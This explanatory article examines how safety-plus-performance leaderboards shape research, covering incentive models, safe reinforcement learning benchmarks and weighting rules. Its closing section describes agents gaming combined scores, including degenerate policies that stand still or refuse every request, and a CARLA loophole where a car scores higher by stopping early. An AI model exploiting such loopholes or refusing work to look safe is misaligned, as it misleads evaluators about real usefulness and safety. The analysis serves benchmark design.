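# How reporting safety next to performance shapes which AI safety methods get built

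## What is a joint leaderboard, and why would it change what researchers build?

A joint leaderboard is a ranking or results table that shows both the safety and the performance of the same AI systems. Small ones appear in machine learning papers, usually as tables comparing the authors' method with others. Public websites host larger ones for language models. Researchers use these tables to decide which methods work, and many expect reviewers to judge their own work by them, so a table's design can affect what researchers try to build. It is less clear how strong this effect is and whether it helps or hurts safety research.

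A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, describes the traditional kind of benchmark as shared data plus a metric that reduces performance to one score, with the top scorers counting as the state of the art. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, define a leaderboard as any ranking of systems by their performance on a shared benchmark. Capability means how well a system performs tasks, whether or not it does so safely. A more capable system can be less safe. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge, yet one may reasonably judge it less safe because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not.

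### An invented results table

Suppose three groups train a delivery robot in the same simulated warehouse. The first trains it only to deliver parcels ("Plain"). The second also subtracts points during training whenever the robot hits something ("Penalty"). The third trains it much as the first did, but adds a simple rule that stops the robot when an obstacle comes close ("Checker"). Plain is the baseline, the existing or simple method used to measure the others' gains.

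| Method | Deliveries per 100 runs | Collisions per 100 runs | Training cost (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (baseline) | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| Penalty | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Checker | 78 | 12 | 12 |

No method in the table is best on every measure. The Pareto frontier is the set of methods that no other method beats on one measure without doing worse on another. On deliveries and collisions alone, Plain and Penalty are on the frontier and Checker is not, because Penalty delivers more and collides less than Checker. If training cost is included, Checker joins the frontier, because it costs less to train than Penalty and is safer than Plain. So whether a method looks worthwhile can depend on which measures a paper reports.

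The frontier doesn't rank its members, so naming a winner requires a rule for combining the separate results. The simplest is a merged score, such as deliveries minus a weight times collisions. With a weight of one quarter, Plain wins with 82.5 points, ahead of Penalty on 77.5 and Checker on 75. With a weight of one, Penalty wins with 70 and Plain drops to last with 60. If the score also loses a point for every hour of training, Checker wins with 54 and the other two tie on 50. The robots are the same in all three cases. A reader who sees only the final score can easily miss how heavily it weighs collisions against deliveries, and may never learn that the winner on 82.5 points hits something 30 times in 100 runs. A simple average also hides a choice about weights. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that averaging over test items treats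 every item as equally valuable, which few people would defend.

A second layout keeps separate columns in one table, as papers do when they report reward and safety penalties on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. This shows all the numbers, but readers tend to overlook the order of the rows. Sorting by deliveries puts Plain at the top and makes its collisions look secondary. In a real example from language research, described by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, listed each model's size but didn't use it in the ranking. Separate columns also don't show how much safety is enough. Ten collisions in 100 runs might be excellent in a warehouse full of cardboard but intolerable in one full of people.

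Finally, a site can publish separate rankings. For example, on the AI Dashboard described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the text and vision lists in late 2025 but ranked ninth on the list for risk. Someone who opens only the capability ranking learns nothing about safety, and even someone who opens both has to match up the entries to see how each model trades capability against safety.

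Separate lists do create more first places, however. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models producers who value winning on each of several leaderboards, and finds that they may gain by entering a model with no chance of winning overall if it can win on one of them. The leaderboards in that model cover different groups of competitors, such as models with openly published weights, not different measures. The same reasoning applies to a separate safety list, which gives developers of cautious methods something to win but also lets the leader on capability leave first place on safety to others.

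### From the table to the next project

Such tables could steer research by influencing a series of human decisions. A reviewer compares a new method's numbers with the rest of the table, and the comparison influences whether a conference accepts the paper, whether a funder supports further work and whether companies adopt the method. Researchers know this, so they lean towards projects they expect to rank well. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a feedback loop of this sort, in which too much emphasis on performance pushes later research further towards performance.

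The invented table shows how this could affect a doctoral student's choice of project. The student might have an idea for a method that would cut collisions to 2 and deliveries to 75. With a weight of one quarter, the method would score 74.5 and come last of four, but with a weight of one, it would score 73 and come first. A student who can work this out in advance may pursue the project in a field that uses the second weight but drop it in a field that uses the first, in which case the method's results will never appear in a table.

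Direct evidence that leaderboards change what researchers build is patchy. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on natural language processing (NLP) said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure; in systems and privacy, reviewers look for proofs and formal guarantees. If that pattern holds more widely, the strength of the incentive depends as much on a field's reviewing customs as on the leaderboard itself. One NLP researcher also responded to leaderboards by looking for gaps in what they cover, instead of competing on benchmarks where scores were already high.

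*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work for a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. The correlation alone doesn't show that rank drives adoption, because good models would probably attract both votes and customers even if no customer looked at a leaderboard. Of the eight people Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed, seven chose their models mainly on peers' recommendations, and five had barely heard of leaderboards. Rankings might still reach them through the peers who made those recommendations. The interviews record what people said about their habits and don't measure funders' decisions, so the link between leaderboards and funding remains an inference.

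### Why effort moves towards what is measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out this logic for wages in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which studies an employer whose worker has several duties, some easier to measure than others. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. This may well make teachers work harder, but critics feared that they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

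In the model, the worker divides effort among tasks and finds that effort burdensome. The employer sees a noisy signal of the effort and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of the signal. The worker puts more effort into a task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra burden. If work on one task makes work on another more burdensome, a higher rate for the first draws effort away from the second.

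An invented example based on these rules shows the effect. Let *p* be a research group's effort on performance and *s* its effort on safety, and let the burden of both together be ½*p*² + ½*s*² + ½*ps* − 6*p* − 6*s*. The squared terms make each further unit of effort more burdensome. The *ps* term makes the two kinds of work compete. The last two terms represent the group's interest in both kinds of work without any reward, which Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for. If the field gives a reward of *a* per unit of performance and *b* per unit of safety, the group does best when *p* + ½*s* = 6 + *a* and *s* + ½*p* = 6 + *b*.

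| What the field rewards | Effort on performance | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Performance, at 3 per unit | 8 | 2 |
| Performance, at 6 per unit | 12 | 0 |
| Performance and safety, at 3 each | 6 | 6 |
| The same, but half the safety score reflects performance work | 9 | 3 |

Raising the reward for performance from 3 to 6 increases the group's total effort and wipes out its work on safety. The group drops safety because work on performance is now better rewarded, not because it has become hostile to safety. Adding a safety score with an equal reward restores the balance, which is the basic case for joint reporting. The bottom row shows the case for caution. Half of each point of the safety score there comes from work on performance, so the reward for safety partly rewards performance too. Effort on safety is 3, compared with 2 when there was no safety score and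 4 when the field rewarded nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how strong the rewards ought to be. When one task is impossible to measure, the best rate for the other is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how the cost of effort rises, and C₁₂ measures how much the tasks compete for effort. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. The numerator subtracts the value of the work that the reward displaces. In the example above, C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, so if safety matters as much as performance and nobody can measure safety, the best reward for performance is at most half of what performance is worth. Noise lowers that reward further.

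They go further when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker can shift attention freely. The employer should then pay a fixed wage, even to a worker who does not mind risk, because any performance pay would draw all the worker's attention to the measured task. Another remedy is to split the job, so that one person does what is easy to measure and another does the rest. Applied to research, this advice would mean toning down the competition on performance or judging safety work separately, neither of which requires a better safety score.

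Unlike an employer, a leaderboard has nobody setting the rate of pay. Haupt and colleagues partly address this by replacing the employer with a benchmark designer, who chooses how much each test item counts while an AI lab decides where to spend its effort. For a single item, they find that the best weight is *xw*/(*x* + *rs*), where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how readily effort improves it, *r* is the lab's aversion to risk and *s* is now the noise in the result. If *x* and *rs* are equal, the item should count for half of its social value. A noisy safety test may therefore deserve a small weight even where safety matters a great deal, and readers could easily take the small weight to mean that safety is unimportant.

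The popular version of this worry is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The wage model shows one way this happens, in which people put less effort into everything unmeasured while the score keeps rising. People can also raise a score without doing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography class the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb, and it has exceptions. In the earlier example, aiming at the scores does no harm when the safety score is clean and the rewards are equal.

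Data on how developers respond to real leaderboards are only beginning to appear. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) combines a model of competing developers with records from LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their competitors, but they kept their particular strengths, and usage spread over more developers. Competition on a shared ranking therefore need not make everyone build the same thing. Diminishing returns alone could explain why developers caught up, since a developer that is behind has easier gains left to make even if it ignores the ranking. The developers were also competing over capabilities such as coding and mathematics, so the study doesn't show whether a developer that trails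 on safety would hurry to catch up.

### What influential papers have valued

How researchers present their work to each other is another kind of evidence. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and marked every property presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, and added other values by consensus as they came up in the text. Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed moderately on which values appeared in each paper, and more closely on which values were common overall.

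Performance came up as a value in 96% of the papers, generalisation (good results beyond the original data or task) in 89%, and efficiency in 84%. But 98% of the papers didn't mention any possible negative effect of the work. Birhane and colleagues noticed that authors often use words such as "progress" and "improvement" to mean accuracy, although one could equally say that a field progresses when its systems become safer. Only 15% of the papers that praised efficiency did so because a method needed few resources; more often, it was because the method could scale up.

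These figures come from famous papers that the team chose deliberately, not from a random sample. A paper counted towards a value if it mentioned that value even once, so the 96% for performance does not mean that authors cared about little else. The latest papers are from 2019, before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. Abstracts in fields such as computer vision still stressed performance, along with generalisability and novelty. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the period, though this may only mean that authors learned to advertise more. Automatic labelling made the larger sample possible,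 but Birhane and colleagues had tested it and found that it favours values that are easy to spot. Neither study can show that leaderboards caused the emphasis on performance, because a field that already prized performance would have built performance leaderboards anyway.

In a 2020 opinion paper about language research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued against the leaderboards themselves. They used the economist's notion of utility, the benefit that someone gets from a good. A person using a model benefits from any gain in accuracy, and also cares about the model's size, speed and energy use. A leaderboard rewards a gain only when it changes the ranking, and it ignores the resources needed to run the model. In their illustration, a basic method gets 78% on some task, an older neural network 81% and a large modern model 92%. A light model with 85% might suit many users very well, but it wouldn't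 top the leaderboard, so the ranking gives nobody a reason to build it. They make the same complaint about robustness and fairness, which users also want and most rankings left out.

The paper also gives the best evidence against reading too much into this, because people built light models anyway. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of its language understanding, though no leaderboard rewarded the savings. Smaller, faster models cost less to run, and that was reason enough to build them. The paper concludes that leaderboards should require developers to report such costs and let each user set the weights and re-rank the models. Six years later, seven of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed still wanted leaderboards to show cost.

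Whether a leaderboard reports safety matters more than whether it reports speed, because user demand does less to make up for a missing safety score. People who run a slow model have to wait for it themselves, so they will look for a faster one with or without a leaderboard. The harm from an unsafe system often falls on someone who had no part in choosing it, such as a person standing in a robot's way.

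## How does safe reinforcement learning rank a method on reward and safety together?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a standard test case is a robot that might hit someone. Papers in the field usually report performance and safety side by side, and researchers have written explicit rules for combining the two results into one ranking. A reader can therefore take published results, change only the rule, and see which method ranks first.

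Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. One run of the task is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is the return. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to raise the average return. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the cost, which records unsafe events. A delivery robot might receive a reward for each parcel it delivers and a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches something it shouldn't.

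Most of the field states the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of a task in which what happens next depends only on the present situation, the agent's action and chance. The constrained version adds a limit on cost:

maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ r_t], subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ c_t] ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, the sums run over an episode, and E means the average over many episodes. The cost threshold d is the highest average cost per episode at which an agent counts as safe. A task can have several kinds of cost, each with its own threshold. Under this definition, a high return doesn't count if the cost exceeds d, and an agent gains nothing by pushing its cost far below d. A person has to choose d because the definition doesn't determine it.

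### How a Lagrangian method works

A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into one that ordinary training can handle. It subtracts the excess cost from the return, with a weight λ:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training then changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. Whenever the cost is above the threshold, a larger λ lowers L, so the update for λ is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

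where η is a small step size. The weight grows while the agent exceeds the threshold and shrinks while the agent is below it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot chooses only its speed *v*. Its return is 20*v* − *v*², because it drops parcels if it goes too fast, its cost is 5*v*, and the threshold is 25. For a given weight, the best speed is 10 − 2.5λ. With a step size of 0.04, training goes like this:

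| Round | Weight λ | Speed | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.5 | 93.8 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 85.9 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 5.63 | 80.9 | 28.1 |
| Eventually | 2 | 5 | 75 | 25 |

The robot ends up exactly at the threshold, with a quarter less return than it started with. The final weight also gives the rate at which return would rise if the threshold were loosened. If the designer allowed one more unit of cost, the robot could gain about 2 more units of return.

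In practice, the weight changes again before the policy has adapted to its last value, and the measured cost is noisy, so the cost tends to swing above and below the threshold. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports larger swings with a Lagrangian method than with one that computes a safe step at every update. A variant of the Lagrangian method that sets the weight with a PID controller, which also responds to how fast the error is changing, spent less of its training far above the threshold.

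### The case for keeping safety apart from reward

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argued against replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty for danger subtracted from the reward. A designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns to behave dangerously if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A fixed penalty also does nothing to keep the agent within the limit during training, even if the final policy is safe.

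The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate instead of a fixed fine, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

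Later experiments support the complaint about guesswork. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained agents with fixed penalties of four different sizes on *HASARD*, a set of safe reinforcement learning tasks built on the video game Doom. In a task where the agent climbs down into a cave and incurs costs when it falls, penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.5 gave average costs of 408 and 399, while a weight of 1 gave 2.3. In another task, where the agent collects weapons, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 cut the reward from 16.4 to 0.13. Either result would have been hard to guess in advance, and knowing a good weight for one task helps little in choosing one for the next.

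Ray and colleagues also argue that constraints suit safety because a safety requirement usually has a threshold, and reducing the hazard beyond it does not make the system meaningfully safer. This is truer of some hazards than others. A motor kept below its temperature limit gains little from running cooler still, but a robot that has 24 collisions per episode is clearly less safe than one that has 5, even though both meet a threshold of 25. Their argument that constraints can be reused across tasks is more convincing. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next.

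Critics of constraints reply that somebody still has to specify the costs. A badly written cost function can leave out a danger just as a badly written reward can, so constraints may move the problem from the reward to the costs. Ray and colleagues answer that an agent could learn costs from human judgements, as agents in other work have learned rewards, and conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s would make this easier. Their experiments use hand-written costs, so they don't test the conjecture.

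### The Safety Gym protocol

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box), each with two difficulty levels that include hazards, which makes 18 environments. The hazards include forbidden areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe interaction counts as 1, whatever the hazard. Ray and colleagues set the threshold at an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5% of steps.

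Ray and colleagues report the average return and the average cost at the end of training, in particular the constraint violation, which is the amount by which that cost exceeds the threshold. They also report the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate matters because a robot that learns in the real world can do harm while it is learning. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, since a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, and a very long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous start.

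Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, regardless of return. Among agents that satisfy the constraint after the same amount of training, one dominates another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. If each agent is better on one measure, neither ranks above the other. They say that other rules may suit other situations.

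The table compares five methods. PPO and TRPO are widely used training algorithms that here ignore cost, and the table also includes a Lagrangian version of each. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) recalculates its penalty at every update to stay within the constraint. Results are averages over all 18 environments, with three training runs in each. All numbers are relative to PPO, so a violation of 1.0 means the method exceeded the threshold by as much as PPO did, and zero means it met the threshold.

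| Method | Return | Constraint violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

For averages like these, Ray and colleagues accept a violation that is zero or within noise of zero. They judged that the Lagrangian methods more or less reliably met the constraint and that CPO did not, which contradicted an earlier study. So both Lagrangian methods rank above the other three, although they earn between a quarter and a third of PPO's return. Neither dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate.

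Some of the safe agents achieved little, which the averages don't show. On the six Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021, while CPO had a return of 0.552 and a violation of 1.065. The rule ranks PPO-Lagrangian higher there too. Without constraints, Doggo learned to walk well, but none of the constrained methods reliably learned to walk safely.

### The same results with a weighted score

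One can test how much the ranking depends on the rule by scoring the same table as return minus *w* times constraint violation. This weighted score is an invented illustration, not part of Ray and colleagues' protocol.

| Method | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | **0.528** | 0.302 | −0.038 |
| PPO | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| CPO | 0.488 | **0.369** | 0.191 |
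| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.322 | 0.318 | **0.313** |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.214 |

As with the invented warehouse robots, the weight *w* alone decides which of the three methods wins. TRPO, which takes no account of safety, wins below about 0.58, CPO wins from there to about 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian wins above that. TRPO and CPO tie where 1.094 − 1.132*w* = 0.784 − 0.593*w*, and the other crossing point is calculated the same way.

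Few readers could say whether 0.5 or 0.8 is the right weight. Because the table measures everything relative to PPO, a weight of 1 means all of PPO's return is worth as much as avoiding all of its excess cost. With a different reference method, the same weight would represent a different preference. PPO-Lagrangian can't rank first at any weight, because TRPO-Lagrangian beats it on both return and violation. PPO-Lagrangian's one advantage is lower cost during training, which this score leaves out.

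Ray and colleagues' rule requires choosing a threshold, *d*, instead of *w*. A threshold is easier to discuss, because people can ask whether 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 are acceptable. But it also creates a sharp cutoff, and current results show how much can depend on which side of it a method falls.

### Current practice: CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a newer benchmark that runs its physics simulation on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, 24 cases in all. The tasks include moving between hazards, walking under a low ceiling, and walking while keeping certain legs off the ground. Each agent trains for 500 million steps, usually in ten separate runs, and counts as safe if its final average cost is below 25.

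The summary table gives each method two numbers. "Safe" is the percentage of cases where its cost stayed below 25, and "wins" is the number of cases where it had the highest reward of any safe method.

| Method | How it treats cost | Wins | Safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward at a fixed weight | 1 | 50 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Raises the weight while cost is over the threshold | 2 | 96 |
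| PPOPID | Does the same with a PID controller | 1 | 79 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining cost budget | 1 | 25 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty while the agent breaks the constraint | 8 | 71 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update and bounds its cost | 6 | 83 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58 |

Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods. They note that PPO-Lagrangian is safe most often but fails to reach high rewards. Someone who chose by the "safe" column would pick PPO-Lagrangian. An unsafe method can't win an individual case, which follows the spirit of the Safety Gym rule. But the win total treats an unsafe result the same as a safe result with a mediocre reward. P3O finished first on wins even though it broke the threshold in 7 of the 24 cases.

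P3O's seven failures look mild in the detailed results, with average costs between 25.2 and 29.0. The summary table counts them as unsafe in the same way as PPO's cost of 1,153 in one of the walking tasks. If the limit for the final check were 30 instead of 25, P3O would be safe in all 24 cases, and so would PPO-Lagrangian, whose only failure was a cost of 25.3. Wins are just as sensitive to the limit. On the easiest version of the task of moving between goals, PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, because FOCOPS had a higher reward of 37.2 but a cost of 25.1.

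A win may also be weak evidence of safety or usefulness. PPO has two wins, as many as PPO-Lagrangian, but both came in cases where the threshold was so loose that an agent could ignore cost and still stay below it. On the hardest version of the leg-lifting task, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because the other safe methods had 0.0. PPO earned 15.6 there, at a cost of 135.9.

The summary also leaves out safety during training, which Ray and colleagues included in their ranking. Tomilin and colleagues report training safety separately, for four methods on the easiest level. Of these, P3O exceeded the threshold by the most on every task but one, and on one walking task its average excess during training was larger than the budget of 25 itself. If the agents were learning on real machines, this would be a serious objection to P3O, which is one of the two methods named as strongest.

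Training a method with different thresholds gives a better idea of how much reward is lost to safety. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. A table with a single threshold can't show this, and a method that does well at 25 may not do well at 15.

### Other ways to present the trade-off

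Safety-Gymnasium, an expanded successor to Safety Gym, shows how far each method is from the cost limit. Ji and colleagues report each method's reward as a fraction of PPO's and its cost as a fraction of the limit, so a cost of 1.10 is 10% too high. They print results that break the limit in grey and the best reward within the limit in green. On one task with the Point robot, CPO has a reward of 0.78 and a cost of 1.10, and TRPO-Lagrangian has 0.72 and 0.91. Readers can see that CPO was close to the limit and decide whether the excess matters, but TRPO-Lagrangian is the result in green. It also ranks above a method with a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 0.82, because the caption says that lower costs are better only above the limit.

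They also chart how much of its training each method spent in each band from "Strongly Unsafe" to "Strongly Safe", which shows some of what a final average leaves out. PPO-Lagrangian spent more time than CPO in both extreme bands, so it was sometimes far over the limit and sometimes needlessly cautious.

HASARD's main table lists each method's raw reward and cost, with results within the cost limit in green and the best of those in bold. If every method exceeds the limit, the table bolds the one with the lowest cost. On the middle level of a shooting task where the agent must avoid harming neutral characters, the bold result is PPOSauté's, with a reward of 6.4 and a cost of 3.2. PPOPID and P3O both earned rewards above 27, but their cost of 5.12 was slightly over the limit. Because the table includes the raw numbers, readers can disagree with its choice.

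Tomilin and colleagues judged PPOPID the most effective method on HASARD because it kept to the limits and usually outperformed the others. They noted that P3O earned higher rewards than PPOSauté but exceeded the limit in several tasks. On CRAX, P3O again exceeded the limit in several cases, yet they called it one of the two strongest methods, while PPOPID won only once. The tasks differ, so the methods' relative performance may really have changed. But CRAX also counts wins, which favours a method with high rewards and occasional small violations.

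SafeOR-Gym takes a different approach, with tasks from industry such as running power stations, blending fuels and managing stocks. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, first find the methods on the Pareto frontier for reward and constraint violation. They rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

S_α = α × reward − (1 − α) × violation

for 101 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1. The best method in an environment is the one that comes first for the largest share of those values. TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall. It was on the frontier in seven of eight environments and came out best in three.

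With this procedure, the benchmark's designers don't have to defend a single weight, but it assumes that all the weights should count equally, including α = 1, which ignores safety. As an illustration, applying the same procedure to the five Safety Gym averages puts TRPO-Lagrangian first for 50 of the 101 weights, only narrowly ahead of unconstrained TRPO, which ignores safety and comes first for 43. CPO comes first for the other 8. Ramanujam and colleagues themselves point out that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and so favour methods with high rewards.

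They therefore also count how often each method met a cost limit of 25, which ranks the methods differently from the count of how often each was best. CPO met the limit in four environments but was never the best method, while SACLag, another Lagrangian method, met it in two and was the best method in two. For most of their tasks, a mathematical solver can find the highest possible reward that respects every constraint, so a method's reward can be compared with that maximum. Most robot benchmarks usually compare a method's reward with that of PPO, whose high reward may come from behaviour that no safe agent could copy.

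### What an average cost hides

Safety Gym leaves the threshold to its users by design. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their own experiments, and Safety-Gymnasium, SafeOR-Gym and CRAX also use 25, but the number means different things across these benchmarks. In Safety Gym it is 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000. CRAX episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps, and some of its costs depend on how far a robot strays into a hazard. In SafeOR-Gym the cost is a sum of penalties for violations such as overfilling storage or using unavailable machines. The threshold of 25 is a convention for comparing methods and doesn't show that anyone has judged that level of harm acceptable.

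Even a well-chosen threshold applies only to the average. One agent in Safety Gym might take 20 unsafe steps in every episode, while another takes none in 98 episodes out of 100 and is unsafe for all 1,000 steps in the other two. Both have an average cost of 20, so both pass, and if their returns and cost rates are also equal, the rule ranks them equally. For a robot that works near people, the second agent's two bad episodes might be the only thing that matters.

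Ray and colleagues mention several constraints that would tell these agents apart. A chance constraint limits the probability of a very costly episode. If the designer allowed a cost above 100 in at most 1% of episodes, the second agent would fail, because its cost exceeds 100 in 2%. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost over the worst episodes. Over the worst 5%, that average is 20 for the first agent and 400 for the second. A designer can also set a limit for each state, so that good behaviour in one state can't make up for danger in another.

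Such measures need more testing, because rare failures are easy to miss. On CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues average the final results over 128 episodes. An agent that fails disastrously in one episode out of 1,000 would have about an 88% chance of completing all 128 without such a failure. One failure with a cost of 1,000 would add only about 8 to the average, so an agent that otherwise had a cost of 15 would still pass. Tomilin and colleagues list using only average cost as a limitation and say that CRAX can accommodate other kinds of constraint.

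The cost itself may also not reflect how severe an event is. By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 both for brushing against a vase and for driving hard into a pillar. Several HASARD tasks do account for severity, for example by assigning a higher cost to a longer fall. But averaging the cost over episodes still lets many harmless episodes offset a serious one.

HASARD also has zero-tolerance versions of its tasks, in which a single violation ends the episode or wipes out most of the agent's progress. On the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian became so cautious that its reward was close to zero in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, which involves climbing down a cave, it learned to reach the bottom without a damaging fall and earned a reward of 194. PPO jumped, took damage and ended the episode with 38.

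## How are combined safety and performance scores gamed?

The over-cautious agents on HASARD's zero-tolerance tasks stayed safe largely by attempting little. A degenerate policy is a trivial behaviour, such as standing still or refusing every request, that scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure. Even if it doesn't rank first, when it beats serious methods, readers can't use the ranking to distinguish those methods from doing nothing.

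Before trusting a ranking, readers can test for this by calculating what a few trivial behaviours would score under its rule and comparing the real entries with those scores. This usually takes only arithmetic. A robot that never moves in Safety Gym, for example, would earn a return of about zero at a cost of about zero. Under the rule that Ray and colleagues used, it would rank above PPO, TRPO and CPO, because all three exceed the cost threshold. With the weighted score from the last section and a weight of 1, it would score 0, level with PPO and ahead of TRPO. The two Lagrangian methods would still beat it on average, but it would roughly match PPO-Lagrangian on the Doggo tasks, where that method also had a return of 0.0.

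Sometimes people find a loophole in the scoring rule and write code to exploit it. At other times, training, or keeping whichever version scores best, produces a system that exploits the loophole without anyone intending it. The results table can look the same in both cases.

### Stopping early on the CARLA leaderboard

CARLA is a driving simulator, and its organisers run a public leaderboard for self-driving agents. Each agent drives a set of routes past junctions, roundabouts, pedestrians and emergency vehicles. The ranking uses a single number, the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions:

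driving score = *R* × *P*.

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* started the penalty *P* at 1 and multiplied it by a fixed factor for each infraction. The factor was 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* used the same factors.

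A product looks like a sensible way to combine the two results. A car that never leaves its starting point gets zero, and so, nearly, does one that finishes the route after hitting everything on it. The loophole lies between these extremes. Suppose a car hits one other vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route. After *d* kilometres it has completed 10*d* per cent of the route, and its score is

10*d* × 0.6^*d*.

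Driving the second kilometre doubles the distance and multiplies the penalty by 0.6, so the score rises by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The third kilometre multiplies the distance by only 1.5, so the score is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and it keeps falling with each further kilometre. If two cars drive equally badly, the one that parks after 2 km scores 7.2, twelve times as much as the one that finishes the route, which scores about 0.6.

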